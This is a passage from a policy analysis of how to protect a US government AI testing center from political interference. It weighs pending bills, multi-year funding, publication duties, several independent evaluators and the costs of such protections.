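The bill would protect the center's remit most firmly. A future Commerce Secretary could not lawfully limit the center to testing Chinese models, although the bill sets no minimum number of tests. The bill would also give the director a place in any White House process on AI policy, which might have helped during the Fable 5 decision.

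Congress would still have to appropriate the authorized money each year, and the $20 million is less than the $27 million the administration requested for fiscal 2027. Appropriators sometimes exceed an authorized amount, but opponents of an increase could cite the lower figure. Transformer attributes the $20 million to a House rule that bars bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee.

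Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the amount "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million and removing the limit on technical experts, but withdrew both proposals, the second because nobody knew the right number. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the issue to endanger the bill. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects the $20 million version to let the center do its present work "maybe a little bit better".

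The bill would also end the center's legal basis five years after enactment. If it became law in December 2026, that basis would expire in December 2031, three months into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorizes money.

The draft Great American AI Act would have authorized $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop, and moved the center out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary would still have appointed the director. The draft's yearly funding, five times what the AI Security and Innovation Act would authorize, would have greatly increased the center's capacity without making its leadership more secure.

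### Where the bills stand

Saxena reports that none of the 11 bills from the draft Great American AI Act had reached the House floor by September 17, when Obernolte said they might be combined for a vote in December. They do not appear to have reached it since. A Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would also write the center into law. MeriTalk reports that senators from both parties introduced it in February 2026 and that a version had cleared committee by voice vote in 2024.

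The annual defense bill offers another way to protect a programme, because Congress treats it as one of the few bills it must pass. The House approved its version by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, eight days after a Senate motion to begin debate failed. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

The bill does not seem to give the center a statutory basis. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes AI provisions in the bill's two versions on matters such as autonomous weapons, incident reporting and military purchasing. By December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were trying to add limits on chip exports. A smaller proposal, Houchin's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would have the Pentagon consult the center's head about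 secure data centers, and so would at least acknowledge the center in law.

All these bills expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first. Democrats, who won both houses in November, will then control the committees. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a testing process led by NIST, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent AI safety agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). President Trump can veto any bill they pass.

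Funding is set for an even shorter period. A stopgap law holds federal spending at fiscal 2026 levels until December 11, so the center has probably not received any of the increase the administration requested.

### Money that lasts longer than a year

An evaluator with several years of funding can finish a round of tests even if its next budget is cut. Britain announces its institute's budgets years ahead. The American center's funding is set each year, and for 2026 it is "up to" $10 million, so NIST could spend less on the center and still follow Congress's instructions. Changing "up to" to "no less than", the wording Federal Budget IQ quotes for NIST's AI work as a whole, would cost nothing and would give the center a minimum.

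Funding that does not need a yearly vote can still be withheld by an agency's own head or reduced by a new law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, draws its money from the Federal Reserve so that it does not depend on annual appropriations. This protected it from unfriendly appropriators for more than a decade. But in February 2025 its acting director, a Trump appointee, declined to request any money for the next quarter, and that summer Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

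Contracts need the same attention as budgets. In April 2025 the contract for running the main public catalogue of software flaws came within a day of lapsing before the government extended it. Lawmakers later planned an amendment to the defense bill that would write the government's role in the catalogue into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). An AI evaluator that rents computing power or hires outside testers could lose them if a contract lapsed, even if its own budget was not cut.

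### A duty to publish or report

The AI Security and Innovation Act would not have prevented the June 2026 halt on publishing model assessments, because it leaves publication to the director. It would also bar the center from publishing any information a developer shared unless the developer agreed. This would encourage companies to cooperate, but it might let them block parts of a report on an unreleased model.

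The yearly report to Congress would cover the center's budget, goals and staff shortages, and any new AI abilities that might affect national security. The bill does not require the report to include results for each model, so Congress could receive the reports without learning what the center had found.

The 2026 defense law has a better template. It requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days of waiving its policy on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified and give the reasons, but classified details can go in a separate annex. A similar rule for the center could require officials who stop it from publishing to tell Congress within 30 days and explain why. Outsiders would then know about a halt without learning how to attack a model.

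The same defense law set no such rule for a Pentagon committee on advanced AI. It told the Pentagon to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, but did not require an announcement and gave the committee no staff or budget of its own. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues could not tell from public sources whether it existed. By contrast, the law requires a Pentagon team on AI model assessment to brief Congress within 30 days of each main milestone.

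A legal duty to publish gives courts and lawmakers a deadline to enforce, but it does not guarantee a report, because the government can still dismiss the people who would produce it. A 1990 US law requires a national climate assessment at least every four years. In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the hundreds of experts working on the next one, and by that summer it had taken down the website that held the earlier editions.

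### Several evaluators

If one evaluator loses its funding or its permission to publish, another can keep working. After the White House told the American center to stop publishing assessments, the British institute's results on American models continued to appear in developers' system cards. When the White House later cut off the institute's access to new models, American agencies could still test them. Neither fully replaced the other, but some government testing continued both times.

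A simple calculation shows how much this helps and where the benefit ends. Suppose each of n evaluators has a chance q of being disabled in a given year for its own reasons, and there is a chance c of an event that disables them all. The chance that none is working is

P = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

With three evaluators and q = 20 percent, P is only 0.8 percent if no shared event is possible. If c is 5 percent, P rises to 5.8 percent. Adding a fourth evaluator then lowers P only to 5.2 percent, while keeping three and halving c lowers it to 3.3 percent. These percentages are invented, but similar figures lead to the same conclusion, that once there are a few evaluators, making them independent of one another helps more than adding more.

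The main risk shared by the British institute, METR and commercial auditors is losing access to models. They all rely on the same few American companies, which have followed White House requests before. A second federal evaluator would add skill but share this weakness. Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the NSA access to the most powerful models before release, for 30 days and possibly 30 more (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). This would be a major gain in legal access, but the NSA and the Commerce Department both answer to the president, so one White House could weaken both.

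Critics can also call a programme wasteful if it overlaps with others. Opponents of the Office of Technology Assessment and the Chemical Safety Board both argued that other agencies already did the work. An evaluator can answer this criticism more easily if it has a distinct job. For example, the NSA could run classified hacking tests while the Commerce Department runs published ones. The two should still share a few tests so that either could check the other's results or take over its work.

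### What protection costs

A protected body is harder to fix when it performs badly. The Chemical Safety Board went through years of complaints about its management before its chairman resigned in 2015, under pressure from Congress and the White House. Strong job protection would also keep the leaders of an AI evaluator in place if they were incompetent or too close to one company.

A detailed mandate can also become outdated. The AI Security and Innovation Act names seven kinds of attack the center should guard against, including jailbreaks and theft of a model through repeated questions. New kinds will appear, but the bill lets the director add tasks and update the definition of a frontier model.

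Expiry dates are another way to keep a law current. Basumallik and colleagues suggest one or two years for detailed military AI rules, so that Congress has to revisit them. But an evaluator with an expiry date could lose its authority whenever Congress fails to renew it in time. A 2015 law that encourages companies to share information about cyberattacks had a ten-year limit and lapsed for several weeks in autumn 2025. Congress has since passed only short extensions, the latest until December 11, 2026. Thirty-five business associations want a ten-year renewal, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. If even a law with that much support can lapse, the center would be safer with a compulsory review every few years that did not end its authority.

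Independence can also reduce an evaluator's influence. Transformer attributes some of the British institute's influence to its close links with the rest of government. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Some American lawmakers have discussed moving the center to the Energy, State or Defense Department, partly because the Commerce Department's main mission is economic growth. The Energy Department has supercomputers and national security expertise, so moving the center there might strengthen it. But the center would still report to the president, and its work might become more secret.

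### Which protections have the best record?

Overlap is the best-supported protection, because it is the only one that has already kept AI testing going through political interference. But its record is short, and nobody knows how well it would work during a long cut.

The next protection is a founding statute with a separate budget line. The Chemical Safety Board had both and survived when the White House tried to close it. The Office of Technology Assessment also had both, but Congress stopped funding it. A statute therefore works best for an evaluator with supporters in both parties and among the companies it tests.

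Placing the programme in the legislature ranks third among the protections against cuts. Congress's audit office has operated since 1921, but its Office of Technology Assessment lasted little more than two decades. Either kind of office would need developers' consent to test an unreleased model. Multi-year funding also has a mixed record. It worked for drug review, which is funded partly by company fees that are renewed every five years, but it failed to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau once the bureau's leaders opposed its work.

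Publication duties take little effort and are worth having, mainly because Congress can see from a missed report that something is wrong. But they have not stopped a determined administration. A fixed term for the director ranks last among the protections in the United States, because after *Slaughter* it may do little more than set the date of the next appointment.
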